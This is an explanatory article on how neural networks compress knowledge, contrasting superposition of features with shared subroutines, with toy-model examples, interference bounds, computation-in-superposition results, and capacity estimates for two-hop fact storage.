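# Superposition and shared subroutines: two ways a neural network compresses what it knows

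## What are the two ways of fitting more knowledge into a network?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and the length of the list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. Each layer transforms its input using weights (also called parameters), which are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. In many layers, each number in the list comes from a neuron, a unit that multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. A network can run short of room in its activations, which it computes anew for each input, or in its weights, which hold everything it retains from training.

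Researchers who study the inside of networks usually describe activations in terms of features, meaning properties of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the common working assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature *i* has direction *v*ᵢ and is present to degree *a*ᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum

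*x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

and a later layer can recover *a*ᵢ, at least roughly, from the inner product of *x* with *v*ᵢ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, supplied the famous early case: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to "queen".

A circuit is the set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. A feature dictionary is a long list of candidates for the directions *v*ᵢ. It usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild recorded activations from only a few directions at a time.

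### Capacity pressure

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and they train on far more text than they can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 7 terabytes. The gap is larger than these file sizes suggest, because at the roughly 3.6 bits per parameter measured in much smaller models, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold under 4 gigabytes. Fitting the training text into that space would require compressing it about two-thousandfold, far more than is possible for text. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the capacity of another family of models at only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

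Capacity pressure is the effect of this mismatch on training. Training favours whatever lowers the average error over the whole text. Weights that hold one phone number lower the error on a page or two, while the same weights used for the spelling of plurals lower it on nearly every page. A network can keep both while it has room, but once it runs out, it is more likely to lose the phone number. Morris and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on growing amounts of text. They distinguished unintended memorisation (information about the particular dataset) from generalisation (information about the process that produced the data). Their models memorised until their capacity was full, after which unintended memorisation fell and the models began to learn "general, reusable patterns".

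That result doesn't show what the network looks like inside after the change, and training could fit more knowledge into a network of fixed size in two quite different ways.

One way is superposition, in which the network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In the sum above, *n* is then larger than the number of entries in *x*. That many directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the inner product with *v*ᵢ also includes a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with *v*ᵢ. This error, called interference, stays small as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

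The other way is to use a shared subroutine, a learned mechanism that applies the same operation with the same weights to many inputs or tasks. Its opposite is a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each input. To add any two numbers from 0 to 99, a table needs 10,000 entries. A mechanism that works digit by digit needs only the 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it also gives the right answer for pairs that weren't in the training data.

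### Sixteen coloured shapes

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from an older debate in neuroscience about how groups of neurons represent things. Simon Thorpe devised a set of example codes for that debate in 1989. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note not presented as novel, uses them to distinguish two ideas. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen possible objects, which each code represents with neurons that are either on or off. The codes can be compared by how many neurons they need, how they handle a combination absent from training, and what a later neuron can read from them linearly, by adding up weighted inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold.

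The simplest code gives each colour-shape pair its own neuron, sixteen in all. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. It uses many neurons, but it gives later layers great flexibility. A later neuron can fire for any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles, because it needs only a positive weight from each chosen neuron. The code can also represent several objects at once. However, what the network learns about one object doesn't carry over to another. If training never showed a red triangle, everything the later layers learned about red objects is in their weights from the other three red neurons, and none of it applies to the red-triangle neuron.

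Suppose a researcher looks for "red" in this network with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations fitted to predict some property. The probe will succeed perfectly by putting a weight of one on the four red neurons and zero on the other twelve. Yet Olah would not say that the network has a red feature, and that seems right, because only the probe's weights group the four neurons together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but finding out whether the network uses it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. A probe can read broad families of properties even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

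Using separate neurons for colours and shapes reduces the count from sixteen to eight. A red square now switches on "red" and "square". This is composition, in which the code represents an object by combining features that can each occur in many other objects. A later neuron can detect "red" through a single weight, or "red square" if its threshold is set so that it fires only when both are on. A red triangle switches on the "red" and "triangle" neurons even if none appeared in training, so whatever the later layers do with red things and with triangles immediately applies to it.

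But a weighted sum with a threshold can no longer pick out the set of black circles and white triangles. A black circle and a white triangle between them switch on "black", "circle", "white" and "triangle", and so do a black triangle and a white circle. The weighted sums for the two objects in each pair therefore add up to the same total, so they cannot both be above the threshold in one pair and both below it in the other. The neurons also cannot distinguish a red triangle beside a blue square from a red square beside a blue triangle, because both scenes switch on the same four neurons. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

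At least four neurons are needed to give each object its own on-off pattern, and four give exactly enough, 2⁴ = 16. Olah calls this maximal superposition. Each pattern stands for a whole colour-shape pair, as in the sixteen-neuron code, rather than for a separate colour and shape. A later neuron can still pick out any single object, but it mostly can't pick out a colour or a shape. Suppose the code assigns 0000 to the red triangle, 1111 to the red square, 0011 to the green triangle and 1100 to the green square. The two red patterns add up to 1111 and so do the two green ones, so again no weighted sum can put both reds on one side of a threshold and both greens on the other. The code also can't show two objects at once, since combining 0011 and 1100 gives 1111, which already means a red square. Because the patterns are arbitrary, nothing carries over to a new combination, and something in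 between, such as Olah's example of a purple square with rounded corners, has no natural place.

The differences grow quickly as the number of colours and shapes increases. With a hundred of each, one neuron per pair takes 10,000 neurons, one neuron for each colour and each shape takes 200, and the dense code takes 14.

### Why composition and superposition compete

Olah argues that the three codes vary along two dimensions, composition and superposition, rather than along one scale from "local" to "distributed". He also argues that the two dimensions compete for the same resource.

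A group of *m* on-off neurons has 2^*m* possible patterns. If *n* features can be present in any combination, each of the 2^*n* combinations needs its own pattern, so *n* can be no larger than *m*. Twenty neurons can therefore hold at most twenty such features. If only one item is ever present at a time, each item needs just one pattern, and the same twenty neurons can hold 2²⁰ items, a little over a million, although reading them out takes a nonlinear step. In Olah's notation, *m* bits store *m* fully composable features or about exp(*m*) items that never combine. On this account, good generalisation comes from composition, and room for more features than neurons comes from superposition. People sometimes credit distributed representations with both, but more of one leaves less room for the other.

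Real features fall between the extremes, which is what makes a mixture possible. A passage of text may be in French, mention a dog and concern tax law, but no passage has half of all conceivable properties at once, and many properties exclude each other. Even the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes leaves most of its patterns idle: it has 256 of them, and single objects use only 16. Olah describes the unused patterns as "holes" in which a network can store further features. To get a sense of how much room they offer, take 1,000 features of which at most three are ever active together. There are about 167 million possible combinations, fewer than 2²⁸, so by counting alone 28 on-off neurons could tell them all apart. The same features would need 1,000 neurons if they combined freely. (This is only a floor. Two patterns can differ without a later layer being able to decode them cheaply.)

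Thorpe also described a fourth code that combines both approaches. The colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. For example, green activates neurons A and B, and square activates D and E. Neuron A means little on its own, but the direction A+B represents green and can be added to D+E to represent a green square.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a mixture of superposition and composition that also bears on the binding problem. If a network represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck have the same representation. An old remedy is to multiply the two vectors by different matrices before adding them, *r* = *Ax* + *By*, where *x* is the animal on top and *y* is the one underneath. With suitable matrices, such as random ones, each feature *v* has two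 nearly perpendicular directions, *Av* and *Bv*, which a later layer can use to determine which animal is where. This requires twice as many directions in the same space, which increases interference. The network uses superposition to get a kind of composition, so the two are not simply opposed.

### Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

Researchers usually encounter the problem through single neurons. Language models contain many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of those neurons.

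Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to several features, since a layer with more features than neurons must use some neurons for more than one. But neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. Suppose two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, each have their own neuron. If the feature directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, the two neurons carry (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2 and (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, yet the feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and they still occupy two dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition based on directions rather than neurons. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all of them to within a stated error. Showing that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions also requires counting the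 recoverable features.

Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Random starting weights can place several features on one neuron, and training can preserve that arrangement even in a layer with neurons to spare. The calculation itself may also call for mixing. A small network can multiply *x* by *y* by approximating (*x* + *y*)² and (*x* − *y*)² and taking the difference, which is 4*xy*. Some of its neurons will fire when either *x* or *y* is large, so someone inspecting them one at a time may suspect superposition, even though the problem has exactly two dimensions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives no demonstrated case of this sort from a real language model, and its author expects superposition to explain a substantial part of what people observe. That seems reasonable, but it is unproven. Elhage and colleagues could establish superposition beyond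 doubt in toy networks because they had chosen the features themselves, but nobody has a list of a language model's features. Feature dictionaries are the nearest substitute, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls it unclear how far their success at finding interpretable features supports the superposition hypothesis.

### Reused features, reused computation, overlapping directions

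Composition and shared subroutines are easy to confuse because both involve reuse, but composition reuses features, while a shared subroutine reuses computation. Suppose a network has separate neurons for four colours and four shapes, and must give the price of each object in a shop. If the prices follow no pattern, the later layers may well need sixteen separate mechanisms, one for each pair of colour and shape. The representation is then compositional, but the computation is a lookup table. If red paint adds a fixed amount to the price of any shape, one mechanism can handle the surcharge for all four red objects. A "red" feature makes that mechanism much easier to build but does not provide it.

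In superposition, circuits can share neurons without sharing a subroutine. According to *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, an early form of the superposition hypothesis was that networks use the same neurons for several circuits to fit in as many circuits as possible. Two circuits share a subroutine only if the neurons and weights they have in common perform the same operation in both. A neuron used both for conjugating French verbs and for reading baseball scores most likely saves space, and nothing the network learned about verbs helps it with baseball.

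The two routes also save different kinds of capacity. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that go by that name, but the two that matter most here are the dimensions of a layer and the information that the weights can store. Superposition saves dimensions. It does not increase the number of states a layer can distinguish, which depends on the layer's width and numerical precision, and it does not reduce the amount of knowledge to be stored. Reading 1,000 features out of 100 dimensions with an explicit linear map still takes 100,000 stored numbers, and the weights must also hold every separate fact attached to those features. A shared subroutine saves stored information, because one adding mechanism replaces 10,000 answers. It does little to reduce the width needed in the layer that feeds it, which still has to represent the two numbers being added.

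Layer width and weight storage are not fully separate limits, because a narrower layer also has fewer weights. Still, capacity pressure, a shortage of room to store information in the weights, affects shared subroutines more directly than superposition, because a layer can be too narrow for its features even when its weights could store more information.

One network can do both. The adding mechanism might read its two numbers from directions that overlap with those for French, dogs and tax law, and write its answer back into the same space. It would then be a single subroutine that computes all 10,000 sums using features in superposition, and it would be subject to interference whenever too many of those features are active at once.

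## How does superposition hold more features than dimensions, and what does it cost?

Superposition is easiest to follow in a network small enough to draw. Elhage and colleagues built one whose only task is to compress a list of *n* feature values into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then rebuild the list. They used synthetic features, setting each feature *x*ᵢ to zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise to a random value between 0 and 1.

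A matrix *W* does the compressing:

*h* = *Wx*

Column *W*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*. The network reads the features back with the same matrix, transposed:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Entry *i* of *W*ᵀ*h* is the inner product of *h* with *W*ᵢ. The bias *b* adds one adjustable constant to each reading, and ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) turns every negative number into zero. Training minimises the average of

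*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where the importance *I*ᵢ, chosen by the experimenters, sets how much an error on feature *i* counts.

In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions for 20 features, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was active on every input, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and did not represent the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it began to represent some of the fifteen too, by letting directions overlap. The overlaps started among the less important features and only gradually reached the most important ones. A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way. Without the ReLU, the 20-feature network represented only the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

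The first overlaps were antipodal pairs, two features pointing in opposite directions. Such a pair needs only one number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only the first feature is active, *h* is positive, so ReLU(*h*) returns its value and ReLU(−*h*) returns zero for the second. If only the second is active, *h* is negative, so ReLU(−*h*) returns its value and ReLU(*h*) returns zero for the first. The scheme fails when both are active. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.5 give *h* = 0.3, so the readout returns 0.3 and 0.

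Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on this case, with two features and one dimension, while varying sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks switched abruptly from ignoring the second feature, to representing both features in the same dimension, to representing only the second. A formula for the loss of each arrangement predicts the same abrupt changes.

### Five features in two dimensions

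With five equally important features, two dimensions and each feature active on 5% of inputs, the trained network's feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the rest are 144 degrees apart. The inner product of two unit-length directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. If we number the features in order around the pentagon, the readings before any bias or ReLU are as follows.

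| Fully active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU sets both readings of −0.81 to zero but leaves the neighbours' readings of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove those too, but it would also lower feature 1's reading to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening the directions. With directions about 1.2 times as long and a bias of −0.45, a fully active feature reads 1 and the other four read 0. However, any feature below about 0.31 of full strength then reads 0 as well. The trained networks learned a slight negative bias, which leaves a little interference but loses fewer weak signals.

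No choice of bias helps much when two features are active. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reads 1.31, which is too high but recognisable. When features 1 and 3 are both active, they nearly cancel each other, and the strongest reading belongs to feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive. With the longer directions and the bias of −0.45, features 1 and 3 both read zero and feature 2 still reads 0.45.

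Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often it happens. Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a feature is active. A feature with no direction adds an average squared error of one third whenever it is active, so keeping two features and dropping three gives an average error of about *p* per input. On inputs with a single active feature, the pentagon with a ReLU and no bias gives an error of only about 0.32*p*. Without the ReLU, the readings of −0.81 also count, and the error rises to 2.5*p*, which is worse than dropping the three features. Elhage and colleagues note that, in general, a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

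Collisions between active features add further error, roughly in proportion to *p*². At *p* = 0.05, two or more of the five features are active on about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% at *p* = 0.5. As features become sparser, the error from collisions therefore falls much faster than the benefit of the extra features.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with the ratio

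*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, half of an antipodal pair scores 1/2, and a corner of the pentagon scores 2/5. In a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a handful of such fractions, each matching a regular shape. They thought it likely that this neatness was partly a quirk of the toy model. Real features differ in importance and frequency, and many of them tend to occur together.

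### Interference in wider layers

Some interference is unavoidable whatever the arrangement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a standard lower limit. If a linear readout returns each feature at full strength, the average squared interference between pairs of features is at least

(*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))

The lower bound on mean squared interference is 0.375 for five features in two dimensions, and the pentagon meets it exactly. For a thousand features in 100 dimensions the bound is 0.009, so a typical interference term has a magnitude of about 0.095. One other active feature therefore adds little error. Ten add an error of about 0.3 if their signs are random, and 0.95 if their signs all match, which is about as large as the signal.

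Superposition needs more width when more features are active at once, because their interference can add up. When features far outnumber dimensions, individual interference terms are around 1/√*m*, where *m* is the width, so *k* active features can produce a total of *k*/√*m* in the worst case. Keeping that total below one half takes a width of more than 4*k*². Shi and colleagues report that, in general, a single linear map that must work for every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can succeed with a width roughly linear in that number, but one layer of a network can't run such a search.

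Borobia and colleagues found that random directions came within 0.05% of the lower limit on average interference in every case they measured, so low average interference doesn't show whether a network has learned a good arrangement. All 40 decoder matrices they examined from published models and dictionaries had more interference than random directions of the same shape, by up to 20% over the limit. Sparse autoencoders fitted to a randomly initialised copy of one model had almost no excess, which suggests that the excess comes from what the models learned. Trained networks plausibly give some features more room than others, which the toy model's even spacing does not capture.

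### Storing features and computing new ones

The toy model's output is meant to equal its input. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a 2025 note in Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, points out that one can also view the model as many tiny circuits in superposition, each of which only passes its feature along. A useful layer has to produce new features from old ones, which is far more demanding.

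A network can store *d*′ features in a number of dimensions proportional to log *d*′, so squaring the number of features only doubles the width needed. This works if only a few features are ever active together and the readout can be slightly off.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study a layer that computes *d*′ pairwise ANDs of yes-or-no features. One output might be on when a text is in French and mentions a dog, and another when it concerns tax law and Germany. They fix the architecture in advance and ask how much information its parameters must hold for the layer to be able to compute any such set of ANDs by changing only the parameters.

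The proof is a count. Choose *d*′ pairs of input features and assign their ANDs to the *d*′ outputs in some order. There are *d*′! possible orders (*d*′ × (*d*′ − 1) × … × 1). Each order is a different function, because the input that switches on exactly "French" and "dog" must light up a different output in each case where the assignment of that pair differs. Two functions can't have the same parameter setting, since the same network with the same parameters always does the same thing. Parameters that take up *B* bits have 2^*B* settings, so 2^*B* must be at least *d*′!, and

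*B* ≥ log₂(*d*′!) ≈ *d*′ log₂ *d*′ − 1.44*d*′

For a million outputs this is about 18.5 million bits. A layer of width *m* that feeds another of the same width has *m*² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the width must grow at least as fast as √(*d*′ log *d*′). Equivalently, a network of width *m* can compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* outputs. A single square matrix with 8 bits per weight would need a width of about 1,520 to hold those 18.5 million bits. That is far fewer than a million neurons, but the reduction is much smaller than the exponential one possible for storing features.

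Allowing mistakes lowers the requirement only slightly. Suppose the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the test inputs, each of which switches on one of the chosen pairs. Adler and Shavit keep only a subset of output orders that differ from one another on more than 2ε of these inputs. A network with these errors is still closer to its intended function than to any other in the subset, so the counting argument still works with fewer functions. Part of the requirement depends on the order of the outputs. If only the set of ANDs matters, the requirement can fall to something proportional to *d*′.

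They also give a construction close to the limit, with on the order of √*d*′ log *d*′ neurons and *d*′(log *d*′)² parameters. Each AND gets its own random group of neurons, and the first step sends both of its inputs to that group. Each neuron in the group adds the two inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Because groups overlap, stray signals appear in some neurons. The next step averages over each group, which weakens the stray signals, and a threshold then removes them. This works well when each input is used in only a few ANDs. An input that feeds thousands of outputs would spread activity across a large part of the layer, so the construction handles those inputs separately.

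The result is exact, so many such steps can be chained without accumulating errors. But it assumes that at most two inputs are active. For *v* active inputs, the resources needed include a factor of 2^*v*, which soon becomes impractically large.

The lower bound gives the number of bits that most functions in a family need, but Adler and Shavit state that a particular function can need far fewer. For example, specifying all 499,500 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 inputs takes about 8.7 million bits if they are in an arbitrary order, but a one-line rule is enough if they are in the obvious order (1 with 2, 1 with 3, and so on).

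### Sharing neurons between all pairwise ANDs

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Kaarel Hänni and colleagues study how to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The direct method uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), so a million inputs require about 500 billion neurons.

Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each connection and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires whenever at least two inputs in its subset are on. A single neuron's firing reveals little, because any of many pairs could have caused it. Averaging all the neurons connected to both "French" and "dog" shows whether both features are on. If they are, every one of these neurons fires. If only "French" is on, a neuron fires only when its subset includes another active feature. Few do, because inputs are sparse and subsets are random,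 so the average stays near zero. The same neurons, grouped differently, are used to detect every other pair.

With the inputs on separate neurons, the required width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, *d*. For a million inputs, Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ *d*)⁸ is already about 25 billion, before constant factors are included. This is a twentieth of the direct method's 500 billion neurons but still far more than the number of inputs. The theorem describes very large layers and does not estimate the width a real layer would need.

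When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer first has to recover them approximately, and the width rises to roughly the square root of their number. Even this width seems to break Adler and Shavit's bound. A layer with *d* inputs produces about *d*²/2 ANDs, so a width of √*d* is close to the fourth root of the number of outputs, while the bound requires at least the square root. Shi and colleagues resolve the conflict by noting that Hänni and colleagues compute one fixed table with a simple rule, while the bound applies to a network that must be able to implement any table in the family. The layer's width also doesn't include the information about which neurons to average to read out a particular AND.

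Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable, because it produces very many combinations of its inputs. The earlier caution about probes therefore also applies to computed features such as "French and dog".

Chaining such layers is also difficult because each one adds error. Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with correction layers, which push values near 0 or 1 back to exactly 0 or 1. They argue that this lets a network of width *m* imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about *m*^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, over many steps. The circuit must stay sparse at every step, so the method would fail if any step switched on many features at once.

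### Packing whole circuits into one network

A language model presumably needs to compute more than ANDs. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extend the idea from logic gates to entire small networks, packed into one larger network that runs only a few of them on any given input. They find that how many fit depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not neurons.

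Suppose the large network is 1,000 neurons wide and each small one is 10 wide. If the small networks sit side by side, 100 of them fit, and most of the large network's weights are zero. Superposition uses those weights too. A large layer has 1,000,000 weights and a small one has 100, so up to 10,000 small networks might fit if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors. That is 100 times as many circuits from the same neurons, but together they have 1,000,000 weights per layer, exactly as many as the large network.

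*Circuits in Superposition 2* reports that the first post, *Circuits in Superposition*, miscalculated how errors spread, and that they would grow too large over several layers. It offers a revised construction. A correction attached to the first post says the broad conclusions change little.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the revised theory by hand-coding a network to perform many separate rotations of two-dimensional inputs, each under its own condition. The theory works in a range of settings, but according to a comment under the post, this range leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. The case for large savings therefore still rests mainly on the mathematics of much wider networks.

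*Compressed Computation* (2025) raises a related concern about the theoretical constructions. Most of them rely on sparse weights, so that each neuron receives little from irrelevant inputs, but the weights of a trained network don't have to be sparse.

### Does training find these solutions?

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, would find them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-studied test of whether it does. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026), the network had 50 neurons and had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs with values between −1 and 1.

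One neuron can compute one ReLU perfectly, so a network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs could handle 50 inputs and ignore the rest. Each ignored input contributes an average squared error of 0.1667 when active, so this naive solution averages 0.0833 across all 100 features. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed all 100 functions with its 50 neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues traced the improvement to a side effect of the architecture. The network had a residual connection, a bypass that adds a layer's input to its output. It also represented the 100 inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which were nearly but not exactly at right angles. The bypass therefore delivered each input along with small amounts of the other 99. Algebraically, the neurons were learning

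*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where the mixing matrix *M* contains those stray amounts. A network can lower its error by fitting part of *Mx* without computing any extra ReLUs.

When they set *M* to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs vanished. To test whether mixing only helped training find a solution that would then work without it, they continued training a mixing-trained network on clean targets, and it immediately reverted to the naive loss. The advantage also grew with the size of the mixing, up to a point, and a random *M* worked about as well as the original. The neurons' weights lined up mostly with the 50 strongest directions of the mixing matrix. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs with no error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully reconstruct how the network reached its loss. Still, the clean-target tests make the original interpretation hard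 to defend.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got a different result by changing the loss. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is largely within one research group.) They removed the bypass, which leaves *y* = ReLU(*x*) as the target, and set each input to be active 2% of the time. The network again learned half the features and dropped the others when trained on squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

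This is probably because higher powers penalize large errors disproportionately. Halving an error cuts its square to a quarter but its fourth power to a sixteenth, so replacing a few large errors with many small ones reduces the loss more under the fourth power. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error nearly evenly across features.

They also worked out how the network did it. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The outgoing weights approximately invert this code. They tested every pair of features whose codewords had the same number of neurons by placing the activity caused by one feature on the other's codeword neurons, and the strongest output switched to the other feature every time. A simplified network built from the codewords and three adjustable numbers had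 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with about 28 times for the naive solution.

This network also has interference, so it returns only about 81% of the correct value for an active feature. Shrinking its outputs reduces the error that active features cause in the outputs for the many inactive ones.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the random sets of neurons resemble those of Hänni and colleagues. It is much less clear how often this happens elsewhere. The 28-fold advantage is in fourth-power error, which this network was trained to reduce. Under squared error, training settled on the naive solution, so either the shared code is worse by that measure or training fails to reach it. Borobia and colleagues saw the same dependence on the loss across 400 small networks. Interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum after training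 on squared error, and almost exactly at the minimum after training on fourth-power error.

Elhage and colleagues' toy model, by contrast, used squared error and still developed superposition, but it only had to store its features. Language models are trained on yet another objective, the probability they assign to the next token. They also have many layers and compute far more varied things, so we can't tell from these experiments which solution they would learn.

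### Fewer neurons, the same table

In the network with 50 neurons, superposition saves neurons but uses more connections. With 100 neurons, each of the 100 features would need one incoming and one outgoing weight, 200 in all. The shared code needs half as many neurons, but it has about 550 large incoming weights and a similar number of outgoing ones.

The same holds for a large table with no pattern. Suppose a layer must relabel a million items arbitrarily, so that item 1 becomes item 48,203, item 2 becomes item 911, and so on. With one neuron per item, the layer's matrix has a million rows, each with a single nonzero entry. Recording where those entries are takes log₂(1,000,000!) bits, the same 18.5 million as before. Adler and Shavit's construction replaces this mostly empty matrix with much smaller, denser ones, and their lower bound applies to these too. For a typical relabelling, the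 weights must still hold at least 18.5 million bits, because the table contains that much information.

Superposition lets a narrow layer do the work of a wide one, though the features interfere with one another. It does not shorten the description of an arbitrary table. A shorter description is possible only when the table has a pattern, such as every item moving one place along.

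## How much does reusing one mechanism save, and can a transformer do it?

Two-hop questions are a good test case because their answers form a large table with a simple pattern. Answering "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" takes two facts: who Bob's mother is (the first hop) and who her boss is (the second hop). Each fact also helps answer many other questions. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) calculates how much a network could save by reusing the facts, then tests whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, achieve that saving.

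Suppose there are *N* people and *R* relations such as "mother" and "boss", and each relation leads from each person to someone chosen at random. Picking out one person from *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. A lookup table needs a separate answer for every person and every pair of relations, which comes to

*N* · *R*² · log₂ *N* bits

A network could instead store only the single facts, as a function *f* that takes a person and a relation and returns another person. It would answer the question by applying the function to its own output, *f*(*f*(Bob, mother), boss), and would need only

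*N* · *R* · log₂ *N* bits

If each hop needs its own copy of the function, the network has to store twice as many bits. The totals below are for 10,000 people and 17 relations, with each answer taking about 13.3 bits.

| Mechanism | Answers stored | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2,890,000 | 38.4 million | 19.2 million |
| Two copies of the function | 340,000 | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
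| One function, applied twice | 170,000 | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |

One function is smaller than the table by a factor of *R*, because the fact about Bob's mother is the first step of 17 different questions. Two copies are smaller by a factor of *R*/2, so they beat the table only when there are more than two relations. The gap widens quickly with longer chains. For three-hop questions, the table takes about 653 million bits, three copies take 6.8 million, and a single function still takes 2.3 million.

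The totals leave out the people's names, which every mechanism has to store, and the machinery that reads the question and calls the function. That machinery doesn't grow with the number of people, so it matters less in larger datasets. Superposition could narrow the layers in all three cases, but it wouldn't change the number of bits.

### Two bits per parameter

The last column of the table uses a figure from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. Nearly all the attributes were random and independent, so no rule could compress them. This let Allen-Zhu and Li calculate how much information each dataset contained.

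They estimated how much of it a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the right answers. An attribute with 1,024 equally likely values carries 10 bits. A model that gives the right value a probability of 1/1,024 is guessing and has stored nothing about the attribute. At a probability of 1/32 it has stored 5 bits, and at 1 it has stored all 10. Dividing the total over all the facts by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter.

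Models of many widths and depths stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even without the blocks of neurons that normally follow each attention step. To reach that figure, each fact had to come up about 1,000 times in training, in whatever wording. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to 1. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not lower the figure, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. Useless text reduced storage even more. When it outnumbered useful text by seven to one, and each useful fact still came up 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Putting a fixed tag in front of the useful passages reduced that loss to a factor of two.

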